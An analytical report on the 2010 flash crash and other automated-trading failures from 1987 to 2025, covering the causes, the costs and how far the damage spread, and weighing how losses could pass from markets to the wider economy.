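The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract is worth $50 times the index, which came to about $55,000 at the time. E-minis trade only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), while the companies' shares and SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, trade on many exchanges.

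### A nervous market and a very large order

Investors had spent the day worrying that Greece would default on its debts. The market was already under strain, according to the regulators' summary reproduced in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). By 2:30 p.m. New York time, the Dow Jones index of 30 big companies was down about 2.5 per cent, and the bids in the E-mini order book had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

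At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it owned against a further fall. The regulators did not name the company, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed, of Kansas. It used an execution algorithm whose only rule was to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume. The company set no minimum price or duration for the sale.

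Only two single-day sales in the previous year had been as large or larger, and the same company had made one of them. For that sale it combined manual trading with several algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. It took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, compared with about 20 minutes for the same number on 6 May.

### Thirteen minutes in the futures market

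High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts, as did arbitrageurs and investors who wanted to keep them. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis while selling SPY or the underlying shares to profit from the gap in price. The high-frequency traders built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, close to their usual combined maximum. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these. The E-mini fell 3 per cent in those four minutes, and the arbitrageurs' selling took SPY down by about the same amount.

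By then few bids were left. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC adviser about how the inquiry was done, gives the number of contracts buyers wanted across the whole order book. The fund company's algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, or 2,700 a minute. The last column shows how long the bids would have lasted at that rate if nobody else had sold and no new bids had arrived.

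| Time | Contracts buyers wanted | Time to use them up |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the day | About 100,000 | 37 minutes |
| Mid-afternoon | Under 50,000 | Under 19 minutes |
| 2:40 | 15,000 | 5 to 6 minutes |
| About 2:45 | About 1,000 | 22 seconds |

Traders could easily have missed that bids were disappearing, because those within about 0.1 per cent of the current price had stayed steady for most of the day, and the spread remained narrow even while the price was dropping. The bids that had gone were at lower prices, and these matter only when somebody sells a lot.

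From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all E-mini trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect, because the firms were passing the same contracts back and forth. The price fell another 1.7 per cent in those 15 seconds.

At 2:45:28 the CME's computers stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. This safeguard takes effect when a run of orders would otherwise move the price too far at once, which for the E-mini meant six index points. Traders could still place and cancel orders, but nothing traded until an auction had set a new price. Selling pressure eased somewhat during the pause, buyers returned, and the price began to rise soon after trading resumed. By 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop.

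### Why a rule tied to volume failed

The rule was sensible enough on a normal day. Heavy trading usually means that there are plenty of buyers, and a seller who accounts for only 9 per cent of it should not disturb the price much. But volume also rises when the same contracts are resold. If one high-frequency firm buys 100 contracts and sells them to a second, which sells them to a third, the two resales add 200 to volume even though nobody has yet bought the original 100 to keep.

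The company's sales raised the trading volume, and the higher volume made the algorithm sell faster, as the economist Donald Marron pointed out in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post written the day after the regulators published their report.

A small model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that other trading stays at 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the algorithm sells changes hands m times within the minute, counting the first sale. The volume in minute t is then

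V(t) = 10,000 + m × 0.09 × V(t − 1)

The algorithm sells 900 contracts in the first minute whatever m is. After that, the speed depends on how often other traders resell.

| Times each contract changes hands (m) | Eventual sales per minute | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 989 | 76 minutes |
| 5 | 1,636 | 47 minutes |
| 10 | 9,000 | 16 minutes |

If m is above 1/0.09, or about 11, the sales get faster every minute until the order is complete. The figures are invented, and nobody knows the true value of m. But they show how an order that a company expected to take more than an hour could finish in 20 minutes, even though the algorithm kept to its 9 per cent throughout.

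The algorithm sold whether the price was falling or rising. It sold the other 40,000 contracts between 2:45 and about 2:51, while the E-mini was recovering, at about 6,700 a minute. This was more than twice its average pace during the fall. Rapid selling therefore pushed the price down only while buyers were scarce.

### Shares at a cent and at $100,000

A separate crisis in shares began at about 2:45, just as the futures began to recover. Many of the firms that normally supplied bids had set their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. In interviews over the summer, these firms told Berman's colleagues that staff had not known whether the prices on their screens were real or a data fault, and that some had feared a cataclysm they had not yet heard about. Staff had also worried that exchanges would cancel trades afterwards. A firm that bought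 a share very cheaply and resold it would owe somebody a share if the exchange cancelled only the purchase.

Some firms widened their spreads and others left the market. Falling prices had also triggered stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell a share once it drops to a certain price. Many of these came from ordinary investors. Brokerage firms that usually filled such orders themselves sent them to the exchanges, where few buyers remained.

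Only "stub quotes" remained in some order books. Market makers had to keep both a bid and an ask in place at all times, so those who did not want to trade posted absurd prices, such as a bid of one cent and an ask of $100,000. Market orders were now filled at these prices. According to IT Brew, shares in Accenture, a consulting company, went from nearly $40 to a cent and back within seconds.

Some large companies fell steeply through real bids, which stub quotes cannot explain. Procter & Gamble was down 23 per cent at one point and 36 per cent a minute later. Almost 500,000 of its shares traded in that minute. Berman found it hard to understand why buyers across the whole market could not produce $25 million for shares in such a company at a 23 per cent discount. The shares rose by more than a quarter in the next five minutes, so anyone who had bought them would have made a great deal of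 money.

The pauses in trading seem to have helped the futures market but harmed the stock market. The exchange for E-mini futures paused trading for everyone at once and reopened with an auction. In the stock market, each firm paused by its own rules while sell orders kept arriving. Regulators later introduced common pauses for individual shares.

Most shares had returned to sensible prices by about 3 p.m. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made at least 60 per cent above or below the share's price at 2:40, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. The cut-off was arbitrary, so someone who had sold a $50 share for $19 got it back, but not if they had sold it for $21.

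### What the high-frequency traders did

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, Journal of Finance, 2017) is the most detailed study of the futures market. Regulators drew part of their account from an early version. The study uses confidential records that identify the account on each side of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. The records cover more than 15,000 accounts.

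Nobody in that market has an official role, so the researchers sorted the accounts by behaviour. To count as an intermediary, an account had to trade at least ten contracts on one of the three earlier days. On average, it also had to end the day holding no more than 5 per cent of what it had traded, and its holdings during the day could differ from that final position by no more than 0.5 per cent of its volume. They called the 16 most active intermediaries "High Frequency Traders" and the rest "Market Makers". About 190 Market Makers traded on a typical day. Accounts kept these labels on 6 May however they behaved, so each group still included any firms that panicked.

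The high-frequency traders' combined holdings never went much above 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers' combined holdings never exceeded 1,500. The two groups could not have absorbed a sell order for 75,000 contracts even if they had all kept trading as usual.

Kirilenko and colleagues then tested whether these traders' holdings moved with the price, second by second, in the same way as on earlier days. While the price was falling, this relationship changed significantly for the market makers but not for the high-frequency traders.

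The high-frequency traders' normal behaviour was already fairly aggressive. On the days before 6 May, they made about 34 per cent of the sales that took up somebody else's bid, but 55 per cent of the last 100 such sales before the best bid dropped. They were unusually good at selling just before the price fell. This does little damage when the next bid is only slightly lower, but on 6 May they traded the same way when the order book was almost empty.

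In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". The published version is more careful about causes, since prices and holdings affect each other. Berman reached a similar view about shares. Seventeen high-frequency firms did 40 to 50 per cent of the trading by value, about as much as usual, and took as much liquidity as they provided. They did not seem to have started the selling, but they "did ride that wave down".

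The finding that these traders behaved normally covers only their completed trades, because the data exclude orders that never traded. The study therefore cannot show who withdrew the missing bids. A firm could have kept trading in its usual pattern while offering to buy much less. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, cite the study as evidence that automated systems can each work as designed and still destabilise a market. That is a reasonable conclusion, but they also say the study showed that intermediaries did not change their behaviour, which it found only for the 16 most active.

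### The dispute over the large seller

The best evidence against the fund company is that it had earlier spread a sale at least as large over hours, and no crash followed. The two sales are not fully comparable, because the order book was much thinner on 6 May. The company said it had not meant to disrupt the market.

The company's algorithm was also far from the only seller. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their holdings sold more than 80,000 E-minis net, of which the algorithm accounted for about 35,000. Investors adding to their holdings bought about 50,000. Without the algorithm, there would have been slightly more buying than selling if everyone else had behaved the same. But the others were partly reacting to the fall, so this arithmetic probably overstates the company's role.

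Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the algorithm never submitted an order that would trade at once. If it only placed offers and waited for buyers, it is harder to see how it drove the price down. The economists Menkveld and Yueshen disagree in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*. Kirilenko and colleagues report that the paper found half of the orders were market orders, which trade at once. Berman accepted that the individual sales did not match every move in the price, but he thought the order affected the price indirectly, by changing how other traders behaved over several minutes.

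### Whether fragmented markets were to blame

Menkveld and Yueshen's own explanation is that the link between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down. Arbitrageurs normally buy the futures and sell the shares, which lets a seller of futures reach the buyers of shares as well. If they stop, the seller can rely only on buyers in the futures market.

A simpler version of the argument is that the crash happened because American shares trade on so many exchanges. This fits the trades at a cent fairly well, since one study found that the funds that fell to stub quotes were those whose trading was most scattered across exchanges. It does not explain how the crash started, however, because the first market to run out of bids was the E-mini, which trades in one place. The New York Stock Exchange had also slowed trading in some shares that afternoon, and other exchanges had stopped sending orders to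 one of its markets. Berman's team expected to hear a lot about this, but the firms that had withdrawn their bids generally said it had not been the problem.

The longer record also fits this explanation poorly. Gao and Mizrach, whose work Encyclopedia.pub summarises, studied US shares from 1993 to 2011 and found breakdowns in every year. Apart from the financial crisis, breakdowns became less common after Regulation NMS, the rules that govern how orders move between competing exchanges. There was not an unusual number of them in 2010.

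### Navinder Sarao's false orders

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. American prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel. A spoofer might offer to sell a huge number of contracts slightly above the current price. Other traders see the offers, expect the price to fall and sell or lower their bids. The spoofer then buys at the lower price and cancels the offers. Sarao did this with software built to his design and, according to The National's *British flash crash trader sentenced to home incarceration for one year*, continued for five years.

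He originally faced 22 charges. Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reported that he pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. He also agreed to forfeit $12.9 million. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in a London jail, plus a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) attributes the light sentence to his "extraordinary cooperation" in identifying other cheats.

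The case established that Sarao broke the law, but not how much he contributed to the crash. The Justice Department regarded him as a significant factor, but no trial tested that claim because he pleaded guilty. His large false offers could plausibly have helped scare away buyers in a thin market. But he spoofed for years, and the market did not crash on the other days. Kirilenko and colleagues' data could not show how much he contributed, because it would not include orders he cancelled before they traded.

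Sarao set out to deceive, but whatever his share of the blame, the rest of the crash did not depend on deception. A 2018 study listed by the AI Incident Database found herding among traders in S&P 500 shares during and after the crash, but no sign of it beforehand. This pattern fits better with programs reacting in the same way to falling prices than with programs all selling on the same bad signal.

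### What the crash cost

People usually put the damage at $1 trillion, which is the fall in the market value of all American shares. Market value is the number of shares in existence multiplied by the latest price, and almost none of those shares changed hands. An investor who held Procter & Gamble shares all afternoon lost nothing from the plunge itself. The main indices were more than 4 per cent down just before the plunge and closed about 3 per cent down.

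People who sold at the low prices realised losses, but the value of the shares traded limits how large these can have been. Between 2:40 and 3:00, about 2 billion shares traded for $56 billion. This is about an eighteenth of the $1 trillion in paper losses, so the realised losses were certainly much smaller.

The regulators' figures allow a rough ceiling:

- More than 98 per cent of the shares traded within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price. If every one of them had sold for a full 10 per cent too little, the sellers would have lost about $6 billion.
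- The remaining 2 per cent is at most 40 million shares, of which the exchanges cancelled the sale of 5.5 million. At the average price of $28, the other 34.5 million were worth just under $1 billion. A 60 per cent loss on all of them would be $0.6 billion.
- The 80,000 E-minis that investors sold before the pause were worth about $4.4 billion. If they went for 5 per cent too little, that adds $0.2 billion.

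The estimated total is about $7 billion, but the true figure is probably less than half that, because the indices fell by only 5 or 6 per cent and stayed near the bottom very briefly. Buyers also gained whatever sellers lost, so most of it was a transfer between investors and not a loss to the economy.

The trades at the most absurd prices involved little money. Preliminary slides by the SEC and CFTC (2010) list about 14,500 trades at prices that had fallen more than 60 per cent. Sellers received about $8 million for the 4.5 million shares in these trades, which would have been worth about $125 million at $28 each.

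Even the $7 billion ceiling is below the $10 billion that Bostrom and Cirkovic consider too small for a global catastrophe. It is above the $1 billion threshold in California's law, though that law would not cover such simple programs. The crash does not come close to the strict standard of lasting collapse or extinction. No bank failed because of it, and people could still pay for things.

Some of the harm is harder to measure. Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* described the effect on ordinary investors' confidence as lasting and "devastating". That may be right, but the same investors had lived through the 2008 financial crisis and were watching another develop in Europe, so it is difficult to say how much of their distrust came from the 20-minute crash.

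It also helped that the plunge ended at about 2:45, more than an hour before the market closed at four. If it had started at 3:50, many shares might have ended the day near their lows. Funds value their holdings at closing prices, and lenders commonly use these prices to decide on margin calls, so some investors could have had to sell the next morning because of prices that had been wrong for only ten minutes.

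## Other trading failures from 1987 to 2025

The flash crash combined one company's badly designed sale with the reactions of thousands of other traders, so people on both sides of the dispute about containment can cite it. Most other trading failures are easier to classify. In some, a single firm's program malfunctions. In others, many programs work as intended but respond to the same event in the same way. In still others, investors who trade with borrowed money have to sell because they have lost too much of their own.

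If trading failures are contained like other industrial accidents, we would expect the firm at fault to bear most of the loss and the disruption to stay in the market where it began. One case fits this pattern almost exactly.

### One firm's faulty program

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software sent millions of orders that no customer had placed. In about 45 minutes it built up positions that lost the firm more than $460 million. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

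Knight's router took a customer's order, such as one to buy 1,000 shares, and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought them all. A function called Power Peg had once done this, with a counter that stopped it when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg, which would now send orders indefinitely if anyone switched it on.

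In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders. The code reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. When orders with that setting arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg.

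Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it owed $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It eventually lost about 7 per cent of the combined $6.65 billion.

Staff had several chances to prevent this. Before the market opened, a Knight system sent them 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but they did not usually read such messages. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit that no automatic control enforced. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

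The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them, so some investors got worse prices than they should have and others got better ones. But Knight bore most of the damage. The losses nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and its parent company merged with a rival the next year. The fine was less than 3 per cent of the trading loss. It was the first that the SEC (2013) had imposed under its market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls against erroneous orders.

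That is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor expect accidents to work. Their account is weaker on whether firms learn in time. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend drill. The SEC found that the firm fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could also send orders by mistake.

### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

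On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 per cent, still its largest one-day percentage fall. Many people blamed portfolio insurance, a strategy in which a fund sells shares by formula as prices fall to keep its total value above a chosen floor.

A simple version shows how the selling grows. Suppose a fund worth $100 million has a floor of $80 million. It keeps three times the difference between its value and the floor in shares, and the rest in cash. The table gives the results, in millions of dollars, of a sudden fall in share prices.

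| Fall in share prices | Fund's value | Value above the floor | Shares it still holds | Shares the rule allows | Shares it must sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 10% | 94 | 14 | 54 | 42 | 12 |
| 20% | 88 | 8 | 48 | 24 | 24 |

This protects a single fund well, as long as someone will buy the shares. If many large funds follow similar rules, each fall in prices makes them all try to sell to the same buyers, which raises g, the strength of the feedback loop.

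President Reagan appointed a commission under the banker Nicholas Brady to investigate the crash. The commission (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) traced the first falls, in the previous week, to a bad trade deficit and a tax proposal that hurt the shares of takeover candidates. On the Monday, portfolio insurers sold index futures equivalent to $4 billion of stock, more than 40 per cent of futures trading excluding the exchange's own market makers. Three portfolio insurers also sold just under $2 billion of shares directly. One institution sold its shares in 13 batches of nearly $100 million each.

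That was only a small part of the $20 billion to $30 billion in sales that the task force estimated their formulas required over a few days. The specialists, the New York Stock Exchange's official market makers, had started Monday with no more than $3 billion to spend. Other traders could see that the insurers still had a great deal to sell, and some sold ahead of them. This was the run that Danielsson and Uthemann describe in their model, except that the traders rushing to sell were people.

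The 1987 crash got worse when arbitrage stopped keeping futures and share prices in line. Arbitrageurs had been buying cheap futures and selling shares through the exchange's electronic order system. Delays in that system after 2 p.m. made this risky, so some of them stopped, which left less buying to support futures prices. Investors who might have bought shares saw that futures implied much lower prices and held back. The Dow fell 508 points that day, almost 300 of them in the last hour and a quarter.

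Tuesday was in some ways more dangerous. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, announced before the opening that it would supply the financial system with cash, and prices rose for an hour. Then futures fell 27 per cent between 10:00 and 12:15. The Chicago exchange suspended futures trading, and the Dow gained 125 points in 45 minutes, but it lost almost 100 of them in the half-hour after futures reopened. In the task force's view, the market finally turned because large companies announced that they would buy back their own shares. The Dow closed 102 points up, and by the evening the planned buybacks came to over $6 billion.

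The official inquiries disagreed about the effect of portfolio insurance. The CFTC (1988) doubted that insurers and arbitrageurs had driven prices down in a spiral. It thought such a spiral could explain at most a brief adjustment between futures and shares, resulting from a general fall in what investors thought shares were worth. The task force's own figures are compatible with this view, because computerised selling programs made up just under 20 per cent of Monday's sales on the New York exchange. Some of the other selling followed no formula. One mutual fund group, for example, sold about $800 million of shares to pay customers who wanted their money back.

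Programmed selling probably made the crash much deeper, because it was so large and took no account of price. The popular claim that computers caused the crash goes further than either inquiry did. Computers also did less of the trading than they would today. Portfolio insurers used a formula to decide how much to sell, but traders in Chicago still sold the futures by shouting across a pit.

### Twelve minutes in US government bonds

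By 2014 programs did much more of the trading, even in US Treasury bonds, which have the largest and most liquid government bond market in the world. Between 9:33 and 9:45 am on 15 October, the yield on ten-year Treasuries dropped by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded. A yield is the return a buyer gets at the current price, so it falls when the price rises. The drop corresponded to a price rise of roughly 1.4 per cent. Unlike in a flash crash, the market ran short of sellers rather than buyers.

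Over the whole day, the yield moved within a range of 0.37 percentage points. Since 1998 it had moved further in a day only three times, each time after important policy news. *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2015), a report by the staff of five public bodies, found no comparable news that morning. Weak retail sales figures had come out at 8:30, but they were only a modest surprise, and the strangest movements began an hour later.

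Firms that trade with their own money, mostly at high speed, did more than half of the trading. During the 12 minutes they kept their spreads narrow but offered smaller quantities. The banks instead widened their spreads, and for a while offered few bonds or none. Trading never stopped, and volume reached a record.

The staff found no single cause. They found an unusual number of trades in which the same firm was both buyer and seller, which can happen when two of its programs trade with each other, but wrote that any causal connection to the swing remained unknown. InvestmentNews' *Banks and speed traders faulted for huge Oct. 15 Treasury price swing* (2015), a Bloomberg story, nevertheless reported the authorities as saying that high-frequency firms had contributed to the swings with orders that cancelled each other out.

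### Sterling at seven minutes past midnight

The fall in the pound on 7 October 2016 has the most precisely recorded timing of these events. The table uses the main trading platform's prices from *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), a report by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks.

| London time | Dollars per pound | Event |
|---|---|---|
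| 00:07:03 | 1.2600 | Heavy selling begins |
| 00:07:11 | 1.2494 | Traders have exchanged £252 million for dollars in eight seconds |
| 00:07:15 | 1.2400 | Chicago's futures exchange pauses for ten seconds |
| 00:07:34 | 1.20 | Several platforms have no bids left |
| 00:07:41 | 1.1491 | Lowest price |
| 00:20 | About 1.23 | Prices settle |

The pound lost almost 9 per cent in 38 seconds and recovered about three-quarters of it within 13 minutes.

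Much of the selling probably came from banks that had sold currency options. A bank that has promised to buy pounds from a customer at a fixed price loses money when the pound falls, so it sells pounds to protect itself, and must sell more as the fall continues. The effect is much like that of portfolio insurance. The BIS group estimated from the records of 12 banks that a fall of this size could have required up to £3.5 billion of sales, mostly to hedge options and partly to carry out customers' stop-loss orders. Trading on the two main venues totalled only a little over £2 billion during those ten minutes. The estimated need to sell also levelled off at around the price where the fall stopped, which may be why it stopped there.

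The timing mattered a great deal because few people trade sterling after midnight in London, and some of those on duty in Asia had little experience with it and low limits on what they could risk. The pause in Chicago may have made things worse, because some market makers relied on futures prices to set their own.

Early reports blamed a Financial Times article about the French president's demand for tough Brexit negotiations, but it appeared at 00:07:13, ten seconds after the selling began. The Irish Times' *What caused October's sterling flash crash?* mentions a suspicion that regulators had been looking at the activity of a trader at Citi in Japan. Citi said that its trading had functioned appropriately, and the BIS group found little or no hard data to support theories of deliberate manipulation. More than a year later, the British regulator, the FCA, concluded in *New data sheds light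 on sterling flash crash* that banks and other dealers had amplified the fall by leaving the market. It still could not say precisely what started the fall.

The losses were small for such a large fall. If everyone on the two main venues had sold at 9 per cent below the proper price, they would have lost about £180 million. Those venues normally handle 10 to 20 per cent of sterling trading together, so the whole market could have lost at most £0.9 billion to £1.8 billion. The true figure must be much lower, since the worst prices lasted seconds. No large bank lost a significant amount, and the BIS group described the effect on other markets as practically non-existent.

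### Forced selling by leveraged investors

In the first full week of August 2007, hedge funds that chose shares by computer model suffered unprecedented losses. Such a fund buys shares that its model rates as cheap and borrows and sells shares rated as expensive. If the whole market falls, the gains on the borrowed shares should offset the losses on the shares the fund owns.

The weakness was that many funds held much the same shares. Suppose a fund with $100 million of its own has bought $400 million of cheap shares and sold short $400 million of expensive ones. A similar fund then has to close its positions, which pushes the cheap shares down 1 per cent and the expensive ones up 1 per cent. The first fund loses $4 million on each side, a total of 8 per cent of its own money, although the average share price has not changed. It may now have to close its positions too.

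Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, proposed that the losses began when one large fund or bank desk sold under pressure, possibly after a margin call. They had no records of the funds' trades, so they simulated a typical strategy and compared it with data on hedge fund returns. The speed of the losses suggested a forced sale to them. In a second paper with the same main title, Khandani and Lo (2011) used data on individual trades to date the selling to 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August and then from the opening until 1 p.m. on 6 August. They also inferred that market makers temporarily withdrew money, starting on 8 August. The identity of the first seller remains a hypothesis.

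August 2007 is also the closest case in this history to the shared models that Gensler warned about. But the funds had built similar portfolios independently, without buying a model from the same supplier, so monitoring suppliers, as he proposed, would not have helped much.

The forced sellers of January 2019 were much smaller investors. Many Japanese individuals borrow yen at low interest rates to hold currencies that pay more, such as the Australian dollar. This is called a carry trade, and it loses money if the yen rises. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Recent Japanese Yen Flash Event* (2019) reports that the yen rose 3 per cent against the US dollar in about 30 seconds on the morning of 3 January, when Japan was on holiday and Apple had just issued a poor sales forecast. About half a minute later, the Australian dollar began to fall, losing 3 per cent in about two minutes.

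Brokers' systems had probably closed many of the individuals' positions automatically by buying yen. Some market-making programs switch off automatically in unusual conditions, and the central bank thought this might have helped widen the gap between bids and asks from about 0.02 yen to between 1 and 3 yen. So the event involved both forced selling and many programs reacting in the same way. Banks and investment institutions seem to have ended it by deciding to buy Australian dollars, after which the market-making programs resumed trading. Both currencies reversed about half of their moves within minutes.

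Investors unwound a far larger carry trade in August 2024. They had borrowed yen to buy shares and other assets around the world, and the BIS's *The market turbulence and carry trade unwind of August 2024* (2024) puts the total very roughly at $250 billion. Then the Bank of Japan raised interest rates, a weak report on American jobs followed, and the yen strengthened. If an investor has $10,000 of her own and a yen debt worth $100,000, a 5 per cent rise in the yen loses her half her money, even if her shares don't fall.

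On Monday 5 August 2024, the Nikkei index of Japanese shares fell 12 per cent, its largest one-day fall since 1987, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2024). Rising volatility had pushed hedge funds and momentum traders, who sell assets that are already falling, past their risk limits. Many leveraged investors also faced larger margin calls. The IMF notes that selling quickly helped protect each firm but probably made the overall fall worse.

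The IMF's October 2024 financial stability report attributes the market turmoil of early August 2024 to the sale of leveraged positions. It discusses algorithmic traders as a future risk, because they have gained large shares of several markets and may sell as prices fall. The report therefore does not show that algorithms caused the crash. Some momentum traders use programs, so algorithms probably played some part, but nobody has measured how large it was.

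The VIX, an index of how much investors expect American share prices to swing, had its largest one-day rise ever that day, but the rise was partly an artefact of how the index is calculated. The BIS's *Anatomy of the VIX spike in August 2024* (2024) explains that the VIX is based on dealers' quotes instead of trades, and that much wider spreads in those quotes helped push it up. Markets stabilised quickly. In The National (2024), the IMF's Tobias Adrian called the episode "more like a blip in retrospect", though he still worried about sharper falls in future.

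Cryptocurrency exchanges have fully automated the margin call. If a trader's stake gets too small, the exchange's software closes the position without giving her time to add cash. On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices plunged. Within about a day, exchanges had closed leveraged positions worth around $19 billion, according to a widely reported count by the data company CoinGlass.

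That figure is the total size of the positions, which is much more than the traders lost. Someone who puts up $1,000 to hold $10,000 of bitcoin can normally lose only the $1,000. If all the positions had tenfold leverage, the traders' own money would have come to $1.9 billion. The figure also comes from exchanges' data rather than an official inquiry, so it is weaker evidence than the figures for Knight or sterling. The episode still shows how completely very simple software can take over forced selling.

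### How far each kind spread

Knight's malfunction spread least. It distorted some share prices for 45 minutes and nearly destroyed one company, which is what the containment view predicts.

The crash of 1987 spread furthest. Share prices in Tokyo and London fell by just under 15 per cent overnight, and by Tuesday the crash had disrupted the payment system. Futures traders settle gains and losses through a clearing house, which collects from the losers and pays the winners. Two New York investment banks had to wait until late Tuesday afternoon for about $1.5 billion from the Chicago clearing house. False rumours that the clearing house was failing kept other traders away, and demand for bank credit almost exceeded supply. The task force judged that the financial system "came close to gridlock", although nobody defaulted.

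Since 2000, forced selling has spread more widely than fast failures in which programs only reacted in the same way. The losses of August 2007 spread from fund to fund, and the yen's jump in 2019 affected the Australian dollar within a minute. The BIS's *Hedge fund exposure to the carry trade* (2024) found that the selling on 5 August 2024 spread across markets worldwide, particularly those where hedge funds had concentrated their positions. By contrast, the 2016 fall in sterling hardly affected anything else.

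Debt is the most likely reason for the difference. A market maker's program that has withdrawn its bids can replace them a minute later, and until then anyone with cash can profit by buying. But an investor who has lost her stake cannot return to the market, and if she fails to pay her lender, the lender may be unable to pay someone else. The crash of 1987 also fits this explanation. Formulas produced much of the selling, but the danger on Tuesday was that people might not pay what they owed.

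Speed seems to have mattered less than Dvorsky feared. Sterling fell further in 38 seconds than most currencies do in a month, but the lasting effects were slight, whereas the more damaging crash of 1987 took days. There are only a few cases, though, and luck may have played a part. Sterling fell when most of its traders were asleep, so few people had to act on the false prices. The BIS group also raised the possibility that a flash event might not correct itself and would leave a market stuck at the wrong price, which did not happen in any of these cases.

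None of these failures comes near the strict standard of lasting collapse. By looser standards, the crash of 1987 is the most serious. Shares lost about $1 trillion in value over four trading days, but only 3 per cent of them changed hands, so sellers bore roughly $30 billion of the loss at most. Both figures are above the $10 billion that Bostrom and Cirkovic's book treats as too small for a global catastrophe, and far below the $10 trillion that would count as one. Knight's loss was less than half of the $1 billion threshold in California's law. The table's last column applies only the dollar figures from these definitions, not their other conditions.

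| Event | Kind | Size | Duration | Reversal | Yardstick reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1987, US shares | Programs reacting alike | Dow down 22.6% in a day | Two days at its worst | A fifth on the next day | Over $10 billion |
| August 2007, hedge funds | Forced selling | Total loss unknown | About a week | Not established | Unknown |
| August 2012, Knight | Faulty program | Over $460 million | 45 minutes | None for Knight | None |
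| October 2014, Treasuries | Programs reacting alike | Yield down 0.16 points | 12 minutes | Within the 12 minutes | None established |
| October 2016, sterling | Programs reacting alike | Down 9% | 13 minutes | About three-quarters | None established |
| January 2019, yen and Australian dollar | Forced selling and programs reacting alike | 3% each against the US dollar | About three minutes | Half within minutes | None established |
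| August 2024, Japanese shares | Forced selling | Nikkei down 12% | One day at its worst | Markets stabilised quickly | Over $10 billion, on paper |
| October 2025, cryptocurrency | Forced selling | About $19 billion of positions closed | About a day | Not established | Probably over $1 billion |

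## Whether a market crash can become a catastrophe

Most of the harm from these trading failures fell on people who were trading. For a crash to hurt people who own no shares, losses have to pass from investors to their lenders, then to employers, and then to workers. They can stop at any of these steps, and after a flash crash they usually stay with the investors.

### How losses spread from prices to jobs

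A fall in prices leads to margin calls only if prices are still low when lenders check them, and lenders often don't check until the close of trading. Even where software checks continuously, as on cryptocurrency exchanges, an investor loses her position only if she has borrowed heavily.

Forced sales do the most damage when other buyers are scarce. Long-term investors usually still have money to spend after a brief plunge, but after weeks of falling prices many have also lost money or want to keep their cash.

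The lender loses money only if the sale brings in less than the debt. The investor in the earlier example put up $20,000 towards shares worth $100,000, so her broker is safe unless the price falls by more than 20 per cent before the broker can sell them. If a hedge fund puts up $2 for every $100 of government bonds, its lender is protected only against a fall of 2 per cent. If a member of a clearing house cannot pay, the clearing house uses the collateral that the member posted, then the member's contribution to a shared fund, and only then its own money and the other members' contributions.

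A lender that loses money may have to lend less, especially if it has little capital (its owners' money, rather than money it has borrowed). Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans and other assets, $4 billion of capital, and a rule that capital must be at least 4 per cent of assets. If it loses $1 billion, its remaining $3 billion of capital supports only $75 billion of assets. It has $99 billion, so it must find new capital or get rid of $24 billion of assets, many of them loans. The damage is worse if nobody knows which banks have lost money, because banks may then stop lending to one another.

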